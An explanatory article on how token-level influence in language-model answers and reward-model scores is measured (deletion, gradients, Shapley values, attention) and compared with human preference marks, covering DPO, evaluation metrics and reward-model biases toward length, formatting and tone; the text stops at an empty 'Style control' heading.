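# Do the most influential tokens in language model outputs match what people prefer?

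## What "influential" and "preferred" mean for a token

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models partly on records of which answers people prefer. Some tokens in an answer matter far more than others, and researchers have several ways to measure this. Other work records which words and passages people like, dislike or correct. Researchers can test whether the most influential tokens match these preferences, but the answer depends on what a token is supposed to influence and what counts as a preference.

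Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and some sights to see there, and gets this answer:

> Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney. While you are there, you could visit:
>
> - the Opera House
> - Bondi Beach
> - the Harbour Bridge

Which words matter in a response can depend on what the reader knows. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to see in Australia's capital, and it lists sights in Sydney. A reader who knows that the capital is Canberra will object to "Sydney", while one who doesn't may be pleased with the tidy list. Chatbots also often open with "Great question!", which gives neither reader any information.

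### From human choices to a trained model

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. These lists include whole words, word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and variants of white space. A word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. The bullets and line breaks in the Sydney answer are also tokens, so formatting can be influential just as a noun can.

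Human preferences usually enter training through comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

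$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

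Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the score to train the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

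where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term grows as the two drift apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. It keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The best solution to the objective above has a closed form: take the reference model's probability for an answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its reference copy:

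$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$. Lowering the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$, with each probability measured against the reference model's.

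The human label applies to a whole answer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO loss breaks down into one term per token, which some later work treats as that token's implicit reward. But the label doesn't specify how to weight the terms. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the update gives every token of the chosen answer the same coefficient, and every token of the rejected answer the negative of that coefficient. If a rater picks the Sydney answer over a curt reply that names Canberra, DPO pushes up "Sydney" with the same coefficient as the bullets. The effects can still differ, because a token's contribution also depends on the text before it and on the parameters that all tokens share, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and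 colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Three meanings of influence

Influence on the score is the change in a reward model's or quality metric's output when someone removes or replaces a token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines it by swapping the token for a filler with little content. The token's influence is positive if the score falls after the swap and negative if it rises. The paper's reward models grade steps of mathematical reasoning and have little to do with taste, but the definition works for any scorer. "Sydney" should have a large negative influence if the reward model detects the error; otherwise, the bullets or the compliment might have the largest effect in the answer.

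A token can also influence what comes after it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then replaced the token at each position with others the model rated as probable there and sampled many continuations from each. When changing a token leads to very different outcomes, they call it a forking token. In their example, a question about the British head of state, an intermediate remark that the year is "2021" leads to Queen Elizabeth, while "2024" leads to King Charles. They also found forks at punctuation marks, where few readers would look for them. In the Australian answer, "Sydney" is the likely fork, since "Canberra" in its place would probably have produced a different list. However much a reader likes or dislikes the last words of that list, they have no influence of this kind because nothing follows them.

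Change under preference training is how much the training raises or lowers a token's probability. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) came close to measuring this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned chat model write an answer, then checked how the untuned model ranked each token at the same position. Across 1,000 examples with a small Llama-2 model, the tuned model's token was the untuned model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose rank changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Great", phrases that introduce a list, apologies and warnings. Factual words mostly kept their rank. By this measure, the compliment and the list in the Sydney answer would stand out, but "Sydney" might not, since the untuned model may well have made the same mistake.

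Lin and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate the effect of preferences, because two of their three model pairs had learned only from example answers and the Llama-2 chat model had learned from both examples and preferences. The pattern also varies with the training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same ranking to models trained for mathematics and reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt. Few tokens shifted, and those were mostly words related to computation and reasoning.

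### What counts as evidence of preference

A choice between two whole answers records a person's overall verdict, including trade-offs, but not the reasons for it. Someone may have chosen the Sydney answer because they liked the list, enjoyed the compliment, or didn't know the capital. The verdicts are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) had four people compare pairs of long answers and found agreement with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

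Saini and colleagues tried to find which parts of an answer carry the preference. They took answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices released by the AI company Anthropic, removed different sets of tokens, and had a fixed reward model rank the results. With complete answers, the ranking agreed with the human choice 67.8% of the time. With only the most frequent tokens left, which are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks, agreement fell to 51.7%, barely above chance. Removing those tokens instead gave 61.4% agreement, compared with 56.7% when the same number of tokens were removed at random. So the rarer words seem to carry more of the preference. But the fragments were ranked by a reward model, not by people, and removing tokens destroys structures such as lists, where an asterisk may mean something it doesn't on its own.

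Marked spans show where a judgement applies, because annotators highlight the text they like or dislike, often with a reason. In the data that CH-Wang and colleagues collected, annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones across 277 answers, so the marks mainly record faults. Unmarked text may be good, dull or unnoticed. Agreement on exact spans was negligible, which the researchers attribute to the task, since annotators didn't have to mark everything and might well have endorsed each other's marks if asked. Annotators can also choose different boundaries for the same complaint. A reader annoyed by "Sydney" could mark the word, the sentence, or the whole list that follows from it.

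An edit gives more information than a mark because it shows what the person would have written instead. But it mixes the words the person objected to with words that had to change as a result. An editor who changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" also has to remove the three sights, even though nobody objected to the sights themselves. CH-Wang and colleagues add that editing by hand is tiring and hard to do at scale.

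Reading behaviour can be measured without asking readers to judge the text. Eye trackers can record how long a reader's gaze rests on each word, which gives a value for nearly every word. This value doesn't show whether the reader liked or disliked the word, since a reader may linger on a word because it is interesting or rare, or because it looks wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

To compare tokens with any of these signals, a researcher needs an attribution method, which gives each token a share of the responsibility for a model's output or score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An attribution is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects what drives the model, and both are matters of degree. Human marks can test only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person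 who could tell by looking whether an attribution was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the attribution.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a fictional system that colours words by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their decisions would improve, although the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A test of faithfulness has to work on the model itself, for instance by deleting the tokens ranked highest and checking that the output changes. They expect no method to pass perfectly and recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem,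 because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

A mismatch between an attribution and human annotations can have several explanations. Suppose an attribution ranks "Great" as the most important token for a reward model's score, while annotators marked "Sydney". The attribution may be wrong, in which case replacing "Great" will hardly change the score. If the score drops sharply, the attribution was right and the model rewards flattery. The annotations may also be incomplete, because annotators looking for errors had no reason to mark "Great", even if it swayed their choice. Agreement is ambiguous too, since an attribution can pick out the words people marked without reflecting the model at all.

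### What depends on a match

When training gives a whole answer one reward, the good and bad parts share it. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. A rewarded answer may contain well-grounded words alongside stock phrases and unsupported explanations, and equal credit reinforces all of them. Penalties can also be spread too widely. In a case from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query for a nonexistent table, "telefone", instead of "phone". The penalty for that one word is spread over the entire response, and credit from other rewards can outweigh it.

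Token-level training tries to credit the tokens responsible for a good result. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) lists several sources of token scores, including the attention weights inside a reward model, models trained with DPO, labels from other AI systems, and records of which tokens a model rewrites. Wu and colleagues consider human labels for every token too expensive to collect, so they use each token's influence on the score instead. On seven mathematics benchmarks, their method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average result to 53.8%, from 48.0% with training on final answers alone. The method weights tokens by the size of their influence and ignores its direction; a version that used the direction did worse. Telling a liked token from a disliked one requires the direction, so the gain is evidence that influence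 is useful for training in mathematics but little evidence about what people prefer.

*Text2Grad* (2025) works in the opposite direction, turning feedback on marked spans into token rewards. Spans from human feedback gave better results than a separate reward for each token, and spans from model-written critiques did better still. Methods that work in either direction assume that the tokens with the highest scores deserve the credit. In mathematics, a correct final answer offers some check on that assumption, but for preferences the check has to come from people.

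A mismatch can also expose a fault in the reward model. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The models overvalued frequent tokens and gave systematically low scores to words for certain groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people", possibly as a side effect of training against harmful output. A chatbot trained with such a reward model may pick up the same bias.

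## How influence is measured and compared with human judgements

An invented example can illustrate how attribution methods work and how researchers compare the results with human marks. A user asks a chatbot when the Berlin Wall fell, and it replies "Great question The wall fell in 1987" (punctuation omitted). The correct year is 1989. In this example, each of the seven words counts as one token, and annotators mark only "1987".

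### Deleting or replacing a token

When Wu and colleagues swap a token for a filler, its influence on the score is

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$$

Here $E$ is the sequence of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model), $R$ is the reward model's score, and $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same sequence with the filler at position $i$. The formula for deletion is the same, except that the second text is one token shorter. Suppose that deleting "Great" changes the example's score by 0.9, "question" by 0.6, "The" by 0.1, "wall" by 0.3, "fell" by 0.2, "in" by 0.1 and "1987" by 0.7. For now, we ignore whether the score rises or falls.

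Measuring influence by removal takes one extra run of the model per token, and every new answer requires a new set of runs. Even so, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the measured effect of removal as the ground truth for methods that need less computation. They study how earlier text influences what a language model writes next, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model's score.

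Deletion's main weakness is that it often produces text nobody would write. Without "1987", the example breaks off at "The wall fell in". Its score may change because the false date has gone or because the sentence is now incomplete, and the formula cannot separate the two. Replacing "1987" with "1989" keeps the sentence whole, but the result then measures the difference between a false date and the true one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists broken coherence and unfamiliar inputs as drawbacks of methods that alter the text.

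An unfamiliar input is a problem because the model has learned nothing about it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. If a researcher replaces the word with a mask, a filler symbol that never occurs in the training data, the classifier returns the same value every time. That value depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training, yet every influence calculation uses it.

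How tokens are removed also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They then removed the same random tokens in five ways, so any differences in accuracy came from the method of removal. Accuracy fell least when they hid the tokens from the model's attention or replaced them with a mask. On film-review sentences, setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did, and deleting the tokens and closing the gaps lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them did.

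Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by training the models on both complete texts and texts with gaps. This raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that reward models usually learn from complete answers, so partial ones lie outside their training distribution.

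Wu and colleagues used the padding token as their filler, which almost never occurs inside an answer. In their mathematics experiments, the trained model's average was 1.3 points lower than with padding when the filler was the mean of all embeddings, 2.4 points lower when it was zeros, and 3.5 points lower when it was the token that marks the end of a response. They argue that the end-of-response token did worst because it is closely tied to whether an answer is complete, so swapping it in adds a signal of its own. These figures measure success in training, which is only indirect evidence about which filler gives the most accurate influence values.

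### The gradient approximation

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the numbers in an embedding change. Multiplying it by the distance between the token's embedding and the filler's gives an estimate of the effect of replacement:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_{\varnothing})$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. One forward run and one backward run of the reward model compute it for all tokens at once, whereas exact replacement takes 501 forward runs for a 500-token answer.

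The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the token and the filler. For example, a reward model's score might rise steeply with the first bit of praise and then level off. With "Great question" in the response, the score is already on the flat part, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate gives "Great" almost no influence, even though replacing the word could lower the score sharply. Wu and colleagues treat their estimates as noisy, so they add them to a step's ordinary reward instead of using them alone.

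One refinement, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at many points between the filler and the token and adds up the results. It captures some of the curvature in the score that a single gradient misses, but each point needs its own pass. A cruder variant uses only the length of the gradient vector. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) applies this variant to metrics that score translations. The length shows how sensitive the score is to small changes at a position. It involves no filler and is never negative, so it cannot show whether the token raises or lowers the score.

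### Shapley values

Deletion and its gradient approximation both consider one token at a time with everything else in place, so they can miss tokens that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose an answer opens with "Great question" and closes with "Hope this helps", and the reward model adds one point for a friendly tone, however many friendly phrases there are. Deleting either phrase alone doesn't change the score, so each gets an influence of zero, even though deleting both would lower the score by a point.

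Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this by averaging over every order in which the parts of an answer could be added. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, apply them to a reward model's score:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all $N$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the score of a text that contains only the parts in $S$. The bracket is the change in score when part $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. In the example with two friendly phrases, each phrase gets half a point because it comes first in half of the orderings, where it adds one point, and second in the other half, where it adds nothing. If the score of the empty text is set to zero, the values always add up to the score of the complete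 answer, whereas deletion effects generally don't.

An exact calculation requires a score for each of the $2^N$ subsets, which means 128 scores for the seven-word answer and more than a million for twenty tokens. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using Owen values, which group the text into nested phrases and mostly add or remove whole groups. The number of runs then grows with the square of $N$. For longer answers, they also use phrases or whole sentences as the parts. A single value for "The wall fell in 1987" takes fewer runs to compute but cannot show the influence of the date alone.

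The problem of unnatural text is worse for this method, because most subsets are scattered fragments. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with blanks and acknowledge assuming that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. In one of their examples, a model had to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The model wrote about scenes that were "disturbing to sit through" but led to a "deeply powerful and moving story". The Shapley values were +4.0 for "moving", +2.2 for "powerful", −0.5 for "disturbing" and −1.8 for "sit". The signs make sense, but a human annotator would be unlikely to pick "sit" as the most negative word in the sentence.

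### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and most reward models, contain many attention heads. At each position, a head computes how much information to take from each position it can see:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes for positions $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is their dimension. The weights for position $i$ are all positive and sum to one. Using them as attributions requires almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway.

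However, a high attention weight is weak evidence of influence. In Llama and other common models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads, although it carries little meaning, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Punctuation and other separators can attract attention in the same way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) attributes the pattern to the first token's position. Putting spare attention there keeps the information at later positions from mixing too much. In the paper's experiments, models trained without a special start token still showed the effect on whatever token came first, though it was slightly weaker.

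Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a token lowered the reward. Cao and colleagues tested an earlier method that distributes the reward according to the attention in the reward model's last layer. In their film-review example, it assigned much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to the earlier words that expressed the sentiment.

Some attention heads are more informative than others. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a small language model about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head gave high weights to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others concentrated on unrelated parts of the text. They therefore learned a coefficient for each head from the measured effects of removing random parts of the text. The resulting weighted sum of attention predicted the effects of removals in new texts about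 as well as methods that repeat the removals each time, and was several times faster. A plain average over the heads was often inaccurate, so the accuracy of attention as an attribution here comes from calibrating it against removals.

### AUC, Recall at K and Spearman correlation

With influence values for the Berlin Wall answer in hand, the next task is to compare them with the annotators' mark. AUC (short for area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one. If $M$ is the set of marked tokens, $U$ the set of unmarked ones and $a_i$ the value of token $i$, then

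$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|M|\,|U|}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{j\in U}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The marked token "1987" has a value of 0.7. That beats "question", "The", "wall", "fell" and "in", and loses to "Great" at 0.9. The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, well above the 0.5 that random values would give.

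Recall at K is the share of marked tokens found among the K tokens with the highest values, where K is the number of marked tokens. Here K is 1 and the highest value belongs to "Great", so Recall at 1 is zero. A random ranking would score 1/7, or 0.14, on average. The attribution is therefore well above chance on AUC but below chance on Recall at K. The results differ because AUC uses the whole ranking, so a marked token ranked near the top still raises the score, while Recall at K counts only the top K tokens. If the attribution is meant to highlight a single word for a reader, Recall is more relevant, because the reader would see "Great", which is not the marked token.

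Rei and colleagues report both measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a related approach that averages precision across several values of the cut-off K, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice.

Some human signals are graded, such as the time a reader spends on each word. Spearman correlation suits these because it compares two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

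$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Take the four most influential words in the example, which deletion ranks "Great", "1987", "question", "wall". A second method that swaps the first two and keeps the rest has a correlation of 0.8 with this ranking. By Recall at 1 the two methods are as far apart as possible, since the second puts the marked word first. High rank correlations can therefore hide disagreement about the tokens at the top.

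### Why the sign matters

The seven changes above are absolute values, so two very different reward models could produce them. One model might penalise the false date, so that deleting "1987" raises the score by 0.7, while deleting any other word lowers it. Another might reward the date, perhaps because it makes the answer look precise, so that deleting "1987" lowers the score by 0.7. Both models would give the same absolute values and the same AUC of 0.83.

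Ranking the tokens from most harmful to most helpful distinguishes the two models. In the first, "1987" is the only harmful word and comes first, so AUC and Recall at 1 are both 1. In the second, "1987" is the second most helpful word and only "Great" ranks below it, so the AUC drops to 1/6, or 0.17. An attribution without signs can show that a model is sensitive to an error, but not that it treats the error as harmful. If annotators had marked words they liked, the tokens would have to be ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

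An attribution method can also estimate the size of an influence correctly but get its direction wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested size and direction separately on film-review sentences. They studied features of GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model. A feature is a pattern of activity that a helper network isolates inside the model. They strengthened each of 116 features and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". They then compared these shifts with attributions from a simple sentiment classifier that took the features as input.

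Shapley values had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, but their correlation with the signed effects was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's raw weights correlated more strongly with the signed effects (0.410) than with their size (0.096). These correlations are for features, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for tokens. But they show that a good result for size doesn't establish that the sign is right.

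In another of their tests, the attribution methods detected added content better than missing content. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance. Token attributions share this limit. People may well reject an answer because it leaves something out, but an omission has no token for an attribution method to score.

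### How far annotators agree

No attribution can fully match annotators who disagree with each other. Suppose two annotators each pick the worst word in every answer and choose the same word 60% of the time. An attribution that also picks one word can match both annotators when they agree, but at most one when they disagree. Its Recall at 1, averaged over the two annotators, therefore can't exceed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Scoring one annotator against the other gives 0.6, so an attribution that reaches 0.6 does as well as a second person, even though 0.6 looks low compared with the theoretical maximum of 1.

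Graded signals have a similar limit. A signal's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of it. If measurement errors are independent, no other measure should correlate with a human signal more strongly than the square root of that signal's reliability. For example, if reading times from two groups of people correlate at 0.49, an attribution can correlate with either group's times at about 0.7 at most.

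The same attribution can get different scores when annotators object to the same error but mark different spans. If a second annotator objects to the false date but marks the whole statement, "The wall fell in 1987", five words count as marked and two, "Great" and "question", as unmarked. Only one of the ten possible pairs, "1987" and "question", is then ranked correctly, so the AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.10. Recall, now at K = 5, rises from zero to 0.6 because "1987", "wall" and "fell" are among the five highest values, but the recall expected by chance also rises, to 5/7, or 0.71.

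Requiring spans to match exactly is stricter still. The detector in *DAMASHA* (2025) finds machine-written passages in documents of mixed authorship. It scored about 0.98 on individual tokens but about 0.45 when span boundaries had to match exactly, because a shift of one or two tokens made a whole span wrong. When spans only had to overlap by at least half, it scored 0.82. These scores compare a model with fixed labels, so they do not measure how well people agree, but they suggest that the strictness of the measure may explain some of the negligible agreement on exact spans in CH-Wang and colleagues' data.

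When an attribution is scored against a single annotator, real mismatches can't be separated from that person's habits. The practical remedy is to have several people mark the same answers and to report how well they agree with each other, on the same measure, next to the attribution's score.

### Testing attributions against the model

Human marks cannot test faithfulness, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests that remove parts of the text and check how the model's output changes. The first removes the k parts with the highest attributions and measures how much the probability of the model's original output falls. The second removes many random sets of parts, predicts each result by adding up the attributions of the remaining parts, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results.

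Familiar methods can do badly on these tests. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs to find the small set of words that best preserves a classifier's decision. LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear formula to the effects of random removals, did worse than random search in 9 of 10 comparisons. Agreement among attribution methods also doesn't show that they are accurate. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, integrated gradients, Shapley values and a simple gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but predicted the measured effects poorly.

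Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution with intervention inside two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The study tested components of the models' layers, not tokens. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention component, which moves information between positions, and an MLP component, which processes each position separately. Every component adds a vector to a running total $h$, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total's entries. It therefore splits into one term per component:

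$$r=w_r^{\top}h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\left(w_r^{\top}\text{attn}^{(\ell)}+w_r^{\top}\text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\right)+b_r$$

Here $w_r$ holds the weights, $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the starting vector and $b_r$ is a constant. Linear attribution takes each component's term as its contribution. In causal patching, the researcher runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and records the change in score.

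Nadaf reports a mean Spearman correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each mean comes from only three preference pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, in which Nadaf patched all 64 components. Other analyses used the full set of about 695 pairs per model. Four of the six correlations were negative, three of them with p-values below 0.05, but those p-values describe the 64 components in one pair and do not show how the result would vary across pairs.

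In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs of the last three layers made the three largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The three largest patching effects were in the first two layers, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can compensate for a change in a late layer, whereas early layers affect everything after them. An early layer can therefore be essential even if it adds little directly to the final sum.

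Some of the gap may come from the experimental design. Nadaf measured contributions at the final token only but patched each component along the whole answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment had a similar mismatch, and their correlations for size rose when they restricted the intervention to the last token. ArmoRM's linear contributions are also approximate, because the model combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while the library by default uses a plain average of their directions.

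The study's result is mainly a reason for caution about shortcuts that infer influence without changing anything, such as attention weights and single gradients. It doesn't show that deleting or replacing tokens gives wrong answers, since both methods change the input and measure the new score, though unnatural text and duplicated effects can still distort their results. The size of the shortcuts' error for tokens can't be determined from six comparisons of layer components. A researcher can measure it by replacing a sample of tokens one at a time and correlating the changes in score, including their signs, with a shortcut's estimates.

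## Length, formatting and position as rival explanations

An attribution can agree with human marks because both depend on a third factor, called a confound. Length is the simplest example. Suppose one answer has four words and another has twenty, with two words marked in each. If the attribution in each answer sums to 1, as attention weights do, and is spread evenly, each word gets 0.25 in the short answer and 0.05 in the long one. All the words within an answer tie, so the AUC within each answer is 0.5.

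Pooling the 24 words gives a different result. Pairing each of the four marked words with each of the 20 unmarked ones gives 80 comparisons. The two marked words in the short answer score higher than the 18 unmarked words in the long one, which makes 36 wins. In 40 comparisons, both words come from the same answer and tie, and each tie counts as half a win, which adds 20. In the last four, a marked word from the long answer scores lower than an unmarked word from the short one. The AUC is 56/80, or 0.70, although the attribution contains no information about which words people marked.

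The false match arises because the short answer has both more influence per word and a larger share of marked words. If the long answer had the larger share, pooling would push the AUC below 0.5. Shapley values can produce the same false match because they add up to the answer's score, so when two answers have similar scores, the longer one has a lower average value per word.

Pooling can also hide a dependence on length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction that estimates the part of a reward model's score that length predicts, then subtracts it. When answers to all the prompts in AlpacaEval, a common chatbot test, were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter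 answers, and three of them depended on length more than before. Training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look better than it was.

### How people respond to style

Much of the evidence on which styles people prefer comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled the site's ranking for length and Markdown, the plain-text codes that produce headings, lists and bold type. The ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style strongly affects a model's rank.

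*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) measures how well features of medical answers predict which ones clinicians prefer when comparing them. Its measure, pseudo-R², is 0 when the features don't help predict the clinicians' votes and approaches 1 when they predict them almost perfectly. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly higher than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551. Refusals and advice to escalate a case barely predicted the votes.

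The study classes length, clarity and completeness as surface features. But the clinicians rated clarity themselves, and a more complete medical answer may well be better. The two figures also add up to more than 1, which suggests that the accurate answers also tended to be clear and complete, so the effects are hard to separate.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can't mark shortness, or any other omission, by selecting a token.

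### How reward models respond to style

Reward models learn from such choices, and some rely heavily on style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by whether the preferred answer has more or less of a given feature than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

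| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Preferred answer has more exclamation marks | Preferred answer has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.94 | 89.34 | 94.33 | 85.57 |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.14 | 77.93 | 90.78 | 71.13 |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.72 | 95.70 | 97.87 | 90.72 |

FsfairX's accuracy drops by 17 points when the preferred answer is the shorter one. The largest model gets 95.70% of those pairs right, so they aren't hard in general. FsfairX scores 94.00% when the preferred answer has more bold text and 66.67% when it has less. All three models score either 66.67% or 100% in the second group, which suggests it contains very few pairs.

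In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. All five reward models failed this test, but in different ways. An older one based on DeBERTa ranked the normal correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but did so much more often with the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a bias towards long answers, penalised the long version and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above it.

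Reward models also respond to tone. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher without such a phrase than with it. Such biases may take little data to create. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% biased data is enough to create a significant bias towards particular formats.

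### Style control

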